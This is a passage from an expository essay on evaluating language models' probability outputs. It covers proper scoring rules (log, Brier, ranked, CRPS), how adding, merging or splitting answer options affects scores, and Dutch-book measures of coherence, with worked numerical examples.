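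- Brier score, directly: 0.5² + 0.7² + 0.2² = 0.78. In two steps: (0.5² + 0.5²) + (0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82.

The gap between the two Brier scores depends on which outcome happens, so a tester can't correct for it by always subtracting 0.04. The scores are 0.98 and 1.22 if the third outcome happens, and 0.38 and 0.50 if the first one does.

Polson and Zantedeschi prove that the log score is the only local, strictly proper score that also has this property, up to a multiplier and a term that depends only on the outcome. For lists of three or more options, locality and strict propriety already imply the log score, so the theorem is best read as another reason to use that score. They also connect the property with Luce's choice axiom, which divides a choice from a full list in the same way.

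This is useful when a model's direct and staged answers disagree, as Jev's did in Joy's experiment. On the question about a tennis net, Jev gave the correct label a probability of 0.83 when asked directly and 0.71 when asked in two steps, so its log loss rose from 0.19 to 0.34. That rise comes entirely from the change in Jev's probabilities, whereas a change in the Brier score would need checking first because the scoring rule alone could have produced some of it.

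Combining questions can also change which forecaster has the better Brier score. In another of McCutcheon's examples, one forecaster gives rain a 1/2 chance in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo, and a second gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. Both treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both. If the tester scores the cities separately and adds the scores, the second forecaster does better, 0.969 to 1.000 (lower is better). If the tester asks one question with four options (rain in both, only in New York, only in Tokyo, in neither), the first does better, 0.750 to 0.844. The second forecaster has the better log score either way, because their forecasts give rain in both cities a probability of 4/15, compared with 1/4 for the first.

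The log score is also much easier to compute for long lists of options. A knockout tournament with 64 players has 63 matches and 2⁶³ possible sets of results. Computing the Brier score requires a probability for every set, whereas the log score is the sum of the scores for the 63 matches, if the forecaster gives each match's probabilities once its players are known. Similarly, if a program returns only the five most likely tokens and the correct answer's label is among them, the tester can compute a log score from that label's raw probability without seeing the rest.

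### Splitting the key

The log score doesn't depend on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options, but it can change when the tester splits the right one. Suppose the tester replaces "iron" with "liquid iron" and "solid iron", and marks "liquid iron" as correct because most of the core is molten. If the model divides its 0.60 into 0.40 and 0.20, its log loss rises from 0.51 to 0.92 even though its beliefs haven't changed.

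By the chain rule, 0.51 of the new loss comes from identifying iron and 0.41 from identifying it as liquid. The added loss seems right, because the model had an extra question to answer and didn't put all its probability on the correct answer. But it means that log losses from broad and narrow label sets aren't comparable. Uniform guessing has a log loss of 5.01 on the 150 labels of CLINC150 and 2.30 on its ten broad categories. The difference of 2.71 comes from guessing among the fifteen labels within a category. To compare the two, a tester can add up the narrow probabilities within each category and score the totals on the broad list.

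Summing probabilities also helps when splitting or adding an option leaves two right answers in the list. If both "iron" and "mostly iron" deserve credit, the log of their combined probability doesn't depend on how the model divided it between them.

### Accuracy, calibration error and guessing baselines

Accuracy changes only when the model's top option changes. When the shop in the earlier example merged its two delivery labels, the model's answer changed from "refund" to "delivery problem". If "refund" is the key, the model's answer is now wrong, but its log loss stays at 0.92 because "refund" still has a probability of 0.40. With coherent probabilities, merging distractors can lower accuracy but never raise it, while merging the key with a distractor can raise accuracy but never lower it.

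Expected calibration error (ECE) also uses only the top option's probability, so a model can be perfectly calibrated by this measure on one list of options and badly calibrated on another. Suppose the shop's model gives "refund" 0.40, "late delivery" 0.35 and "lost parcel" 0.25 for every message, while the true shares are 40%, 10% and 50%. It always answers "refund" with a confidence of 0.40 and is right 40% of the time, so its ECE is zero. If the shop merges "refund" and "late delivery" into one category, the model's confidence becomes 0.75, but it is right only half the time, so its ECE is 0.25. The probabilities for "late delivery" and "lost parcel" were already wrong in the longer list, but ECE didn't include them. If all three probabilities had matched the true shares, no merger would have caused a calibration error.

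Testers often compare a score with what uniform guessing would earn. For the Brier score, this baseline is

(1 − 1/N)² + (N − 1)/N² = 1 − 1/N,

and for the log loss it is ln N. Going from four options to ten raises the first from 0.75 to 0.90 and the second from 1.39 to 2.30. Bickel rescales each rule so that uniform guessing scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 1, whatever the number of options. This amounts to one minus the ratio of the score to its baseline. Entropy has a similar correction, division by its maximum of ln N.

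The next table applies these corrections to the question about Earth's core, with the model's beliefs fixed throughout.

| List | Log loss | Brier score | Entropy / ln N | Log score, rescaled | Brier score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four options | 0.51 | 0.235 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| "Cheese" added, at zero | 0.51 | 0.235 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Basalt and quartz merged | 0.51 | 0.245 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
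| All distractors merged | 0.51 | 0.320 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Iron split into liquid and solid | 0.92 | 0.475 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The corrections make the scores depend on the list of options in a way that the log loss didn't. Adding "cheese" makes the model look more skilled and more certain, although it has only ignored an absurd option. Merging basalt and quartz lowers the uncorrected entropy from 1.03 to 0.94 but raises the corrected entropy from 0.75 to 0.85, so a paper could report that the model became more certain or less certain depending on which entropy it used.

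The baseline assumes that someone without knowledge would find every listed option equally plausible. This is reasonable if the distractors are good, but not if they include an obviously implausible option such as "cheese". Rescaling stretches all models' scores equally when every question on a test has the same number of options, so it can change their ranking only when the number varies. After rescaling, an improvement of 0.1 in log loss becomes 0.14 on a two-option question and 0.04 on a ten-option question.

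### Zero on the right answer

A local score depends only on the probability the model gives the key, which makes the log score harsh when that probability is tiny. If it is zero, the log loss is infinite, and the average stays infinite however well the model does on later questions. Selten thought this too severe for a mistake about something very improbable. He also objected that forecasters seldom have good grounds for choosing between one in 100,000 and one in ten billion, although the log score treats these very differently.

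McCutcheon defends the penalty, arguing that anyone who really gave an outcome zero probability would accept any bet against it at any odds, even after losing such bets. A forecaster who gives the outcome even a one in a trillion chance gets a loss of only about 28 if it happens. McCutcheon answers Selten's other complaint with the example of a coin that has a one in 100,000 chance of landing on its edge. If a forecaster puts that chance at one in ten billion, the average extra loss is about 0.0001 per toss, because the coin so rarely lands that way.

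This defence fits forecasters who state their own probabilities. In tests of language models, a zero often comes from how the probability was measured. If a model would give the right answer 10% of the time, there is a 12% chance that it never does so in twenty samples, and the tester then records a probability of zero instead of 10%. Rounding can also produce a false zero in a system such as Jev, which reports probabilities in steps of 0.01.

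Testers usually avoid this by setting a floor, but the choice of floor affects the result. With a floor of 0.001, a single zero among 100 questions adds 0.07 to the average log loss, and with a floor of one in a million it adds 0.14. That is more than the difference between forecasters A and B. Testers can also add one imaginary sample of each option before computing the shares. An answer that never appeared in twenty samples then gets 1/24 on a four-option question and 1/30 on a ten-option question, so with this method the log score depends on the number of options.

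The Brier score can't get worse than 2, its value for complete certainty in a wrong answer, and it hardly distinguishes a probability of 0.001 from zero. Greenberg, who designed a program for training human forecasters, lists such a limit among the properties a practical score should have, so that one or two very bad predictions don't dominate the total.

### Near misses

Log loss depends only on the probability a model gives the correct option, so the model gets no credit for putting the rest on an option that is nearly right. Suppose the options are four stages of a disease and the patient has stage 1. One model gives 0.60 to stage 1 and 0.40 to stage 2. Another gives 0.60 to stage 1 and 0.40 to stage 4. Both have a log loss of 0.51.

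The Brier score is 0.32 for both, so it doesn't distinguish between them. It depends on how evenly the wrong options share their probability, but not on how close those options are to the truth. This follows from Selten's second requirement, which says that reordering the options must not change the score. A score that meets it can't take into account that stage 2 is next to stage 1.

The ranked probability score, which Machete traces to Epstein in 1969, gives up that requirement on purpose. It goes through the boundaries between neighbouring categories. At each one, it compares the probability the model gave to everything up to that point with 1 if the outcome lies there and 0 if it doesn't, squares the difference, and adds up the results:

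| | Stage 1 or lower | Stage 2 or lower | Stage 3 or lower | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 on stage 2 | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.40 on stage 4 | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 | 0.48 |

Lower scores are better, so the near miss is penalised a third as much as the far one. With only two categories there is one boundary, and the ranked score is half the all-options Brier score. Machete cites a study of UK inflation forecasts by Boero and colleagues, who found that the ranked score separated individual forecasters better than the quadratic score did and attributed this to its sensitivity to distance.

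However, the ranked score is more sensitive to splitting than either of the others. If a doctor inserts a new stage between 1 and 2 and both models give it zero probability, the scores rise to 0.32 and 0.64, because the new boundary moves every later stage one step further from the truth. An impossible option can therefore change the score a great deal, provided it sits between the outcome and the model's wrong guess.

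For numbers such as prices or case counts, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids this by making the comparison at every possible value and integrating over the whole scale. It therefore measures distance in the units of the quantity rather than by the number of categories.

### One threshold or all of them

A yes/no question that asks whether a number exceeds a threshold merges all the values above the threshold into one option and all the others into a second. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) showed that this merger can reverse the ranking of weak and strong models.

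Merrill and colleagues asked 28 models to forecast quantities in a simulated strategy game, such as a civilisation's treasury, territory, population or number of cities. These quantities tend to grow fast and sometimes collapse. Each model gave five percentiles for each forecast, ranging from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers scored these forecasts with CRPS. They then used the same forecasts to calculate the probability that each quantity would exceed its median outcome across 55 simulated worlds, and scored those probabilities with the Brier score.

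On the same set of outputs, more capable models did better under the Brier score, with a rank correlation of +0.50 between capability and performance, but worse under CRPS, with a correlation of −0.51.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A population turns out to be 80, and the threshold is 100. One model gives a 70% chance of 80 and a 30% chance of 200. Another gives a 75% chance of 80 and a 25% chance of 2,000. At the threshold, the second model is better, with a squared error of 0.0625 against 0.09. CRPS multiplies each squared error by the distance over which the model was wrong:

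- First model: 0.30² × (200 − 80) = 10.8.
- Second model: 0.25² × (2,000 − 80) = 120.

The yes/no question treats 200 and 2,000 as the same answer. In the study, the more capable models extrapolated the growth further and raised their upper estimates, which worsened their scores when the growth stopped.

Merrill and colleagues tested whether the reversal depended on the choice of threshold, using weekly measles counts in US states from 1928 to 1962. For forecasts 16 weeks ahead, the correlation was −0.40 under CRPS but positive under the Brier score at all nine thresholds they tried, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the outcomes. They conclude that the reversal comes from using a single threshold, whatever its value.

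That can't be the whole explanation. CRPS is the Brier score added up over all thresholds, so a model with a worse CRPS than another must also have a worse Brier score at some thresholds. Those thresholds are presumably above the 90th percentile, where the overshooting forecasts were and which the check didn't cover. Merrill and colleagues recommend using a score that covers the whole range or including thresholds far up in the tail, which fits this explanation better.

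CRPS doesn't always rate stronger models worse. Across all six quantities in the game, its correlation with capability was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest. The correlation was −0.62 on simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined, but +0.61 on series that grew linearly before a similar decline.

It is also debatable which score is the right one for the game. Outcomes should fall below a model's 90% point nine times in ten, but at the longest horizon they did so only 61% of the time on average. The more capable models came closer to 90%, so raising their upper estimates improved their calibration at that point even though it worsened their CRPS. For someone deciding whether to issue a warning once cases pass a fixed level, the relevant score is the Brier score at that level. But a forecast ten times too high would badly mislead a hospital deciding how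 many beds to prepare, and the Brier score would not reveal the error.

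## Which invariances a model can fairly be asked to meet

A change to the list of options should alter some of a model's probabilities and leave others alone. One assumption is enough to work out which. Suppose the model has a probability for every possible answer before it sees a list, and all it learns from the list is that the right answer is on it. It should then divide each listed option's probability by the total for all the listed options:

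P(answer | the right answer is listed) = P(answer) / (sum of P over the listed options).

Applying the rule to the question about Earth's core gives a total of 0.90 for the original four options and 0.96 when nickel is added.

| Answer | No list | Four options | Nickel added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 0.540 | 0.600 | 0.563 |
| Magma | 0.225 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
| Basalt | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.094 |
| Quartz | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
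| Nickel | 0.060 | – | 0.063 |
| Anything else | 0.040 | – | – |

The odds of iron against magma are 2.4 to 1 in every column, because the rule divides both probabilities by the same number. The probability of "basalt or quartz" is the sum of the probabilities of basalt and quartz, and the calculation doesn't use the order of the options.

Confidence in iron rightly falls from 0.60 to 0.56, because the longer list includes nickel, which the shorter list had ruled out. A model that kept iron at 0.60 would have to take nickel's share from the other options, which would raise the odds of iron against magma to 2.8 to 1. So a tester can't require both the confidence and the odds to stay the same.

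Accuracy can fall for the same reason. If a model gives the correct answer 0.30 and every listed distractor less, it answers correctly. Adding a distractor to which it gives 0.35 makes it answer incorrectly, even though its knowledge hasn't changed.

### When the list is a clue

The assumption fails if the examiner's choice of options depends on which answer is right. The full rule is then

P(answer | list) ∝ P(answer) × P(list | answer),

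where the last factor is the probability that the examiner would have written this list if that answer were the key. The odds between two options stay the same only if this factor is equal for both.

The Monty Hall problem shows how much this can matter. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and there are goats behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is and never reveals it, opens door 3 and shows a goat. (If the car is behind door 1, the host picks between the other two at random.)

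| Car behind | Before | Chance that the host opens door 3 | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Door 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Door 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doors 1 and 2 started with even odds, and removing a third option has made door 2 twice as likely as door 1. If the host had opened door 2 or 3 without knowing where the car was, and happened to find a goat behind door 3, that outcome would have had a probability of 1/2 whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, so the odds would still be even. The contestant sees the same thing in both cases. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) traces the usual mistake to ignoring the host's protocol, meaning what the host would have done in every case. Ignoring the protocol is safe under a condition statisticians call "coarsening at random".

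Examiners have to choose wrong options with the correct answer in mind, because a good distractor is wrong but not obviously wrong (*Assessing Distractors in Multiple-Choice Tests*, 2023). In *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020), the test writers started from the correct answer and based distractors on mistakes that students had made in interviews. Options chosen this way can contain clues to the answer. After training, Qwen3 4B picked the correct answer on 41% of MMLU-Pro questions when it was given only the options.

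Suppose an examiner is three times as likely to list granite, another rock, when the correct answer is magma as when it is iron. If granite appears among the options, the model's odds of iron against magma should fall from 2.4 to 1 to 0.8 to 1, making magma its best answer. A test of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) would count this change as a failure, although the model reasoned correctly from what it knew about exams.

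In most such tests, however, a program adds the option, so what a model learned from human examiners no longer applies. A tester could say so in the prompt, and if the odds still moved, that learning would no longer justify the shift. The same justification is unavailable for a classifier that gets the same labels for every message, because a fixed list can't depend on the message. Nor does it seem to cover the shifts that Rajput and colleagues found when they added a label from an unrelated field, since such a label is poor evidence for either of the original two.

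Someone who doesn't know the protocol can still limit their expected loss. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant who always switches doors wins two times in three, however the host chooses which losing door to open, because the first choice is right only one time in three. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) generalises this by treating the problem as a game against a quizmaster and choosing the probabilities with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

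### Order, parts and wholes

The order of the options carries no information if someone shuffled them, but a model can rely on this only if it has evidence that they were shuffled. The cybersecurity test writers always listed the correct answer as option A while drafting, for convenience. Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability to an examiner having forgotten to shuffle such a four-option draft. The correct answer is then at A with probability 0.10 + 0.90/4 = 0.325, and at each other position with probability 0.225, so the model should multiply the odds of A against any other option by 1.44. This would justify a slight preference for A in close cases, but not the same preference after the prompt has explained that the order is random.

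Additivity requires no assumption about the examiner, because "basalt or quartz" is true exactly when one of its parts is, whatever else the model has learned. But the comparison must involve the same event and the same information. The electricity bill in Joy's experiment made this difficult because "utility" could mean two things.

To avoid that difficulty, Li and colleagues defined three labels in every question and stated that exactly one applied. On 160 items, Jev's separate yes/no probabilities for the three labels still added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. Jev's developer points out that the probabilities in a choice question depend on which options are listed, whereas each yes/no question is answered independently. This accounts for the difference between iron's 0.60 and 0.54 in the example above, which is legitimate if the list may be incomplete. But in Li and colleagues' questions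 the three labels covered every case, and Jev's probabilities for the same label still differed by 0.09 on average between the two formats.

| Demand | When it is fair |
|---|---|
| The probabilities of the parts add up to that of the whole | Always, for the same events and the same information |
| Reordering changes nothing | The order is random, the model has reason to know it, and no option refers to another's position |
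| A new option leaves the odds between the others alone | The choice of options doesn't depend on the key, and the new option isn't a near-duplicate |
| A new option leaves confidence or accuracy alone | Only if the model had already ruled the new option out |

### What a bettor could win

An old argument for coherence is that someone could take money from an incoherent forecaster. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of bets at the corresponding prices is guaranteed to lose money. Philosophers call a combination with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.

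Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for these bets in forecasts of stock returns. In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance of a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 38.33% for 0 to 1, and 81.67% for −1 to 1. A trader could buy a $1 bet on each narrow range for 78.33 cents in total and sell a $1 bet on the wide range for 81.67 cents. If the return falls in the wide range, the trader collects $1 on one narrow bet and pays $1 on the wide one. Otherwise, none of the bets pays out. Either way, the trader keeps the 3.34-cent difference, or 1.1 cents per dollar staked across the three bets.

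The measure of incoherence is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar. It also indicates how much the probabilities would have to change to become coherent. In this example, changing each of the three by 1.1 percentage points would be enough. Across 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

Incoherent probabilities matter even though people don't usually bet against chatbots, because people do act on the probabilities. For example, a program might send a message to billing if the probability that it is a refund request is above one half, and to general support if the probability that it is some other request is above one half. An incoherent model can trigger both rules or neither. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.8 27B, when its probabilities were read from its first token, gave both a statement and its negation a probability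 below one half in 196 of 480 pairs.

The argument is weaker when the two questions come with different information. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) imagines training text by two writers, one asserting a claim and one denying it. The first writes 70% of the text in one style, and the second writes 70% of the text in another. The best prediction of the text then gives the claim a 70% probability in the first style and 30% in the second. A trader could buy a $1 bet on the claim at 30 cents, sell it at 70 and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model would not remove the gap, because ordinary training never compares the two answers.

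Style is evidence about the author in that text, so it is hard to call the model irrational for using it. Dragonevskiy accepts this but argues that people choose the style of their questions freely, so a question's style is no longer evidence about the claim. It is then fair to require the model to assign the same probability to a claim under different wordings, but only if whoever deploys the model has declared those wordings equivalent.

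### Is there one belief to be consistent with?

The two authors also support a more radical view, that a language model is a collection of responses to different texts, with no single belief for those responses to contradict. Training rewards good predictions for each text separately. A model can write as a doctor, a sceptic or a character in a novel, and nobody expects these to agree. Filbry and colleagues point out that bets pay out on events, so the probability axioms don't constrain a model's probabilities if those belong to descriptions instead.

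Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became less coherent when the request mentioned that the writer had drunk coffee that morning, and much less coherent when it included a gut feeling of "around 70%". Random variation explains little of the incoherence in the original forecasts, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

By contrast, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that one number can summarise many of a model's answers. They asked models about 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. They made 16 requests about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They inferred a degree of belief from a model's answers to some of the requests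 and used it to predict the model's other answers.

These predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but were much worse for weak models. For the most capable models, a single stated probability was over 90% as useful for prediction as the belief inferred from all the other answers.

This is good evidence against the claim that strong models give unrelated responses. It is weaker evidence that a model holds a single belief, because two doctors who read the same file would also give answers that predict each other's. Stated probabilities for the same case also varied within a model, and for Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, about half of that variation came from which reasoning text the model had happened to write first. A single number can also predict a model's choices well even if the model's stated probabilities are inconsistent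 with each other.

The program that sorts messages needs two consistent probabilities whether or not a belief lies behind them, so the dispute about belief doesn't settle what a user can demand. The radical view does affect the scope of a fair test. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

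### The format people will use

A practical tester might ignore these invariances. If a shop always sends a model the same ten labels in the same order, the model's accuracy and calibration on that list matter, but a failure on another list doesn't affect the shop.

An example from *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) supports this. A model forecasts an event that happens half the time. It answers 0% or 100% when asked whether the event will happen, and is always right, but it always answers 50% when asked whether the event won't happen. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, even though the two probabilities always add up to 50% or 150% instead of 100%. The model is still an excellent forecaster for someone who only asks the first question.

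Incoherence can also reach a decision without costing much. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, studied models that choose which data to collect next. They call a model coherent if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing the new data. They then compared two formulas for choosing data that always agree for a coherent model. Two of their models were about equally incoherent, but the formulas disagreed on 80% of decisions for one and 26% for the other. The average cost of a disagreement was 0.030 nats of log loss for the first and 0.0035 for the second. Across the models, this cost depended on accuracy and was unrelated to the amount of incoherence. Reason and colleagues call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict". (These were mostly small statistical models, not language models.)

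The practical view is right for a fixed format and a single question, but the shop should also check each label separately. If a model avoids the last option and "lost parcel" is always last, the position bias becomes a bias against lost parcels. Overall accuracy may not reveal this if such messages are rare.

But few uses stay that simple. The shop may open an eleventh department, or its program may start to combine answers to several questions, and then the sum of the probabilities matters. A public chatbot has no fixed format, because users phrase their questions however they like. Tests for these uses need to cover the likely changes as well as the current format, and the bettor's argument applies to exactly those changes.

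### Passing the tests without knowing anything

A model that gives every option the same probability is right 25% of the time on four-option questions, yet it passes every reordering test. It also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), since the odds between any two options are always even.

This model does fail when a tester merges options, because "basalt or quartz" gets 1/3 instead of 1/2. But a model that spread its probability evenly over a fixed set of detailed answers, then added up the probabilities of the answers each option covers, would pass that test too. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is absurd but coherent.

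Training can produce the same problem. When Dragonevskiy trained a model only to avoid losing bets, its losses on statements and their negations fell about a hundredfold, but half the runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term prevented this without lowering accuracy. A larger model, with seven billion parameters, had almost no measurable incoherence left, but it was also nearly certain about most items.

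Extreme confidence makes many consistency checks easy to pass, since probabilities of 1 multiply to 1. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested the rule that a model told the answer to the first step of a two-step question should be at least as confident about the second step as about the whole question. The model's stated confidence broke this rule on only 4.9% of questions, but it was close to 100% on almost every question, whether the answer was right or wrong. When they measured confidence by how many of 16 sampled answers agreed, calibration was much better, but the model broke the rule on 31% of questions.

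The 31% probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country where a painter was born, and it gives Paris a high probability because it has wrongly identified the painter as French. If the prompt then states that the country is Kiribati, the model may reasonably give its answer a lower probability. It now has new information and is answering about a different country from the one it had assumed, so the drop doesn't violate the laws of probability. Sampling error will also have caused some of the violations, because a share based on 16 answers has a standard error of up to 0.125.

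### Coherence as a measure of quality

Several proposals from 2026 would evaluate models by coherence as well as accuracy and calibration. The main attraction of coherence is that it can be measured without an answer key. Andrews and Sarkar applied their measure to forecasts of stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can score for accuracy yet.

A coherence test can prove that a model is miscalibrated. In Li and colleagues' questions, exactly one of three labels was right, so the probabilities of "yes" should have averaged 1/3 across the labels. Jev's averaged 0.380, which was too high by 4.7 percentage points whichever labels were correct. Kato extends this reasoning to calculate the smallest calibration error consistent with a model's answers. In the main tests, which covered four models and two datasets, the seven results ranged from 0.029 to 0.194.

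These are minimums, so a result of zero means only that the answers alone can't prove an error. Even the absurd stock forecaster would get zero. A tester also can't report the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities as the calibration error. In one of Kato's examples, that distance is 3/16, but the largest calibration error that can be proved for the individual answers is 1/16.

Coherence checks also reveal contradictions on single items that average out in a calibration report. They don't show which of two conflicting answers is better, as Joy's opposite results for Jev and Laya demonstrated. More coherent models tended to be more accurate in Andrews and Sarkar's comparison, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between their profit measure and the Brier score. But the Brier scores all fell between 0.197 and 0.216, while the profits differed by a factor of nearly a hundred, so a large gain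 in coherence went with a small gain in accuracy.

Measured incoherence depends on how the tester asks the questions. Adding events to a set can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, so models are comparable only on the same set of questions. Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 return ranges at once removed nearly all its incoherence. In Li and colleagues' study of Qwen3.8 27B, the sum of the probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.293 on average when the researchers read them from the model's first token, and by 0.122 when the model stated them. The first-token sums were usually too low, while the stated sums were too high on average.
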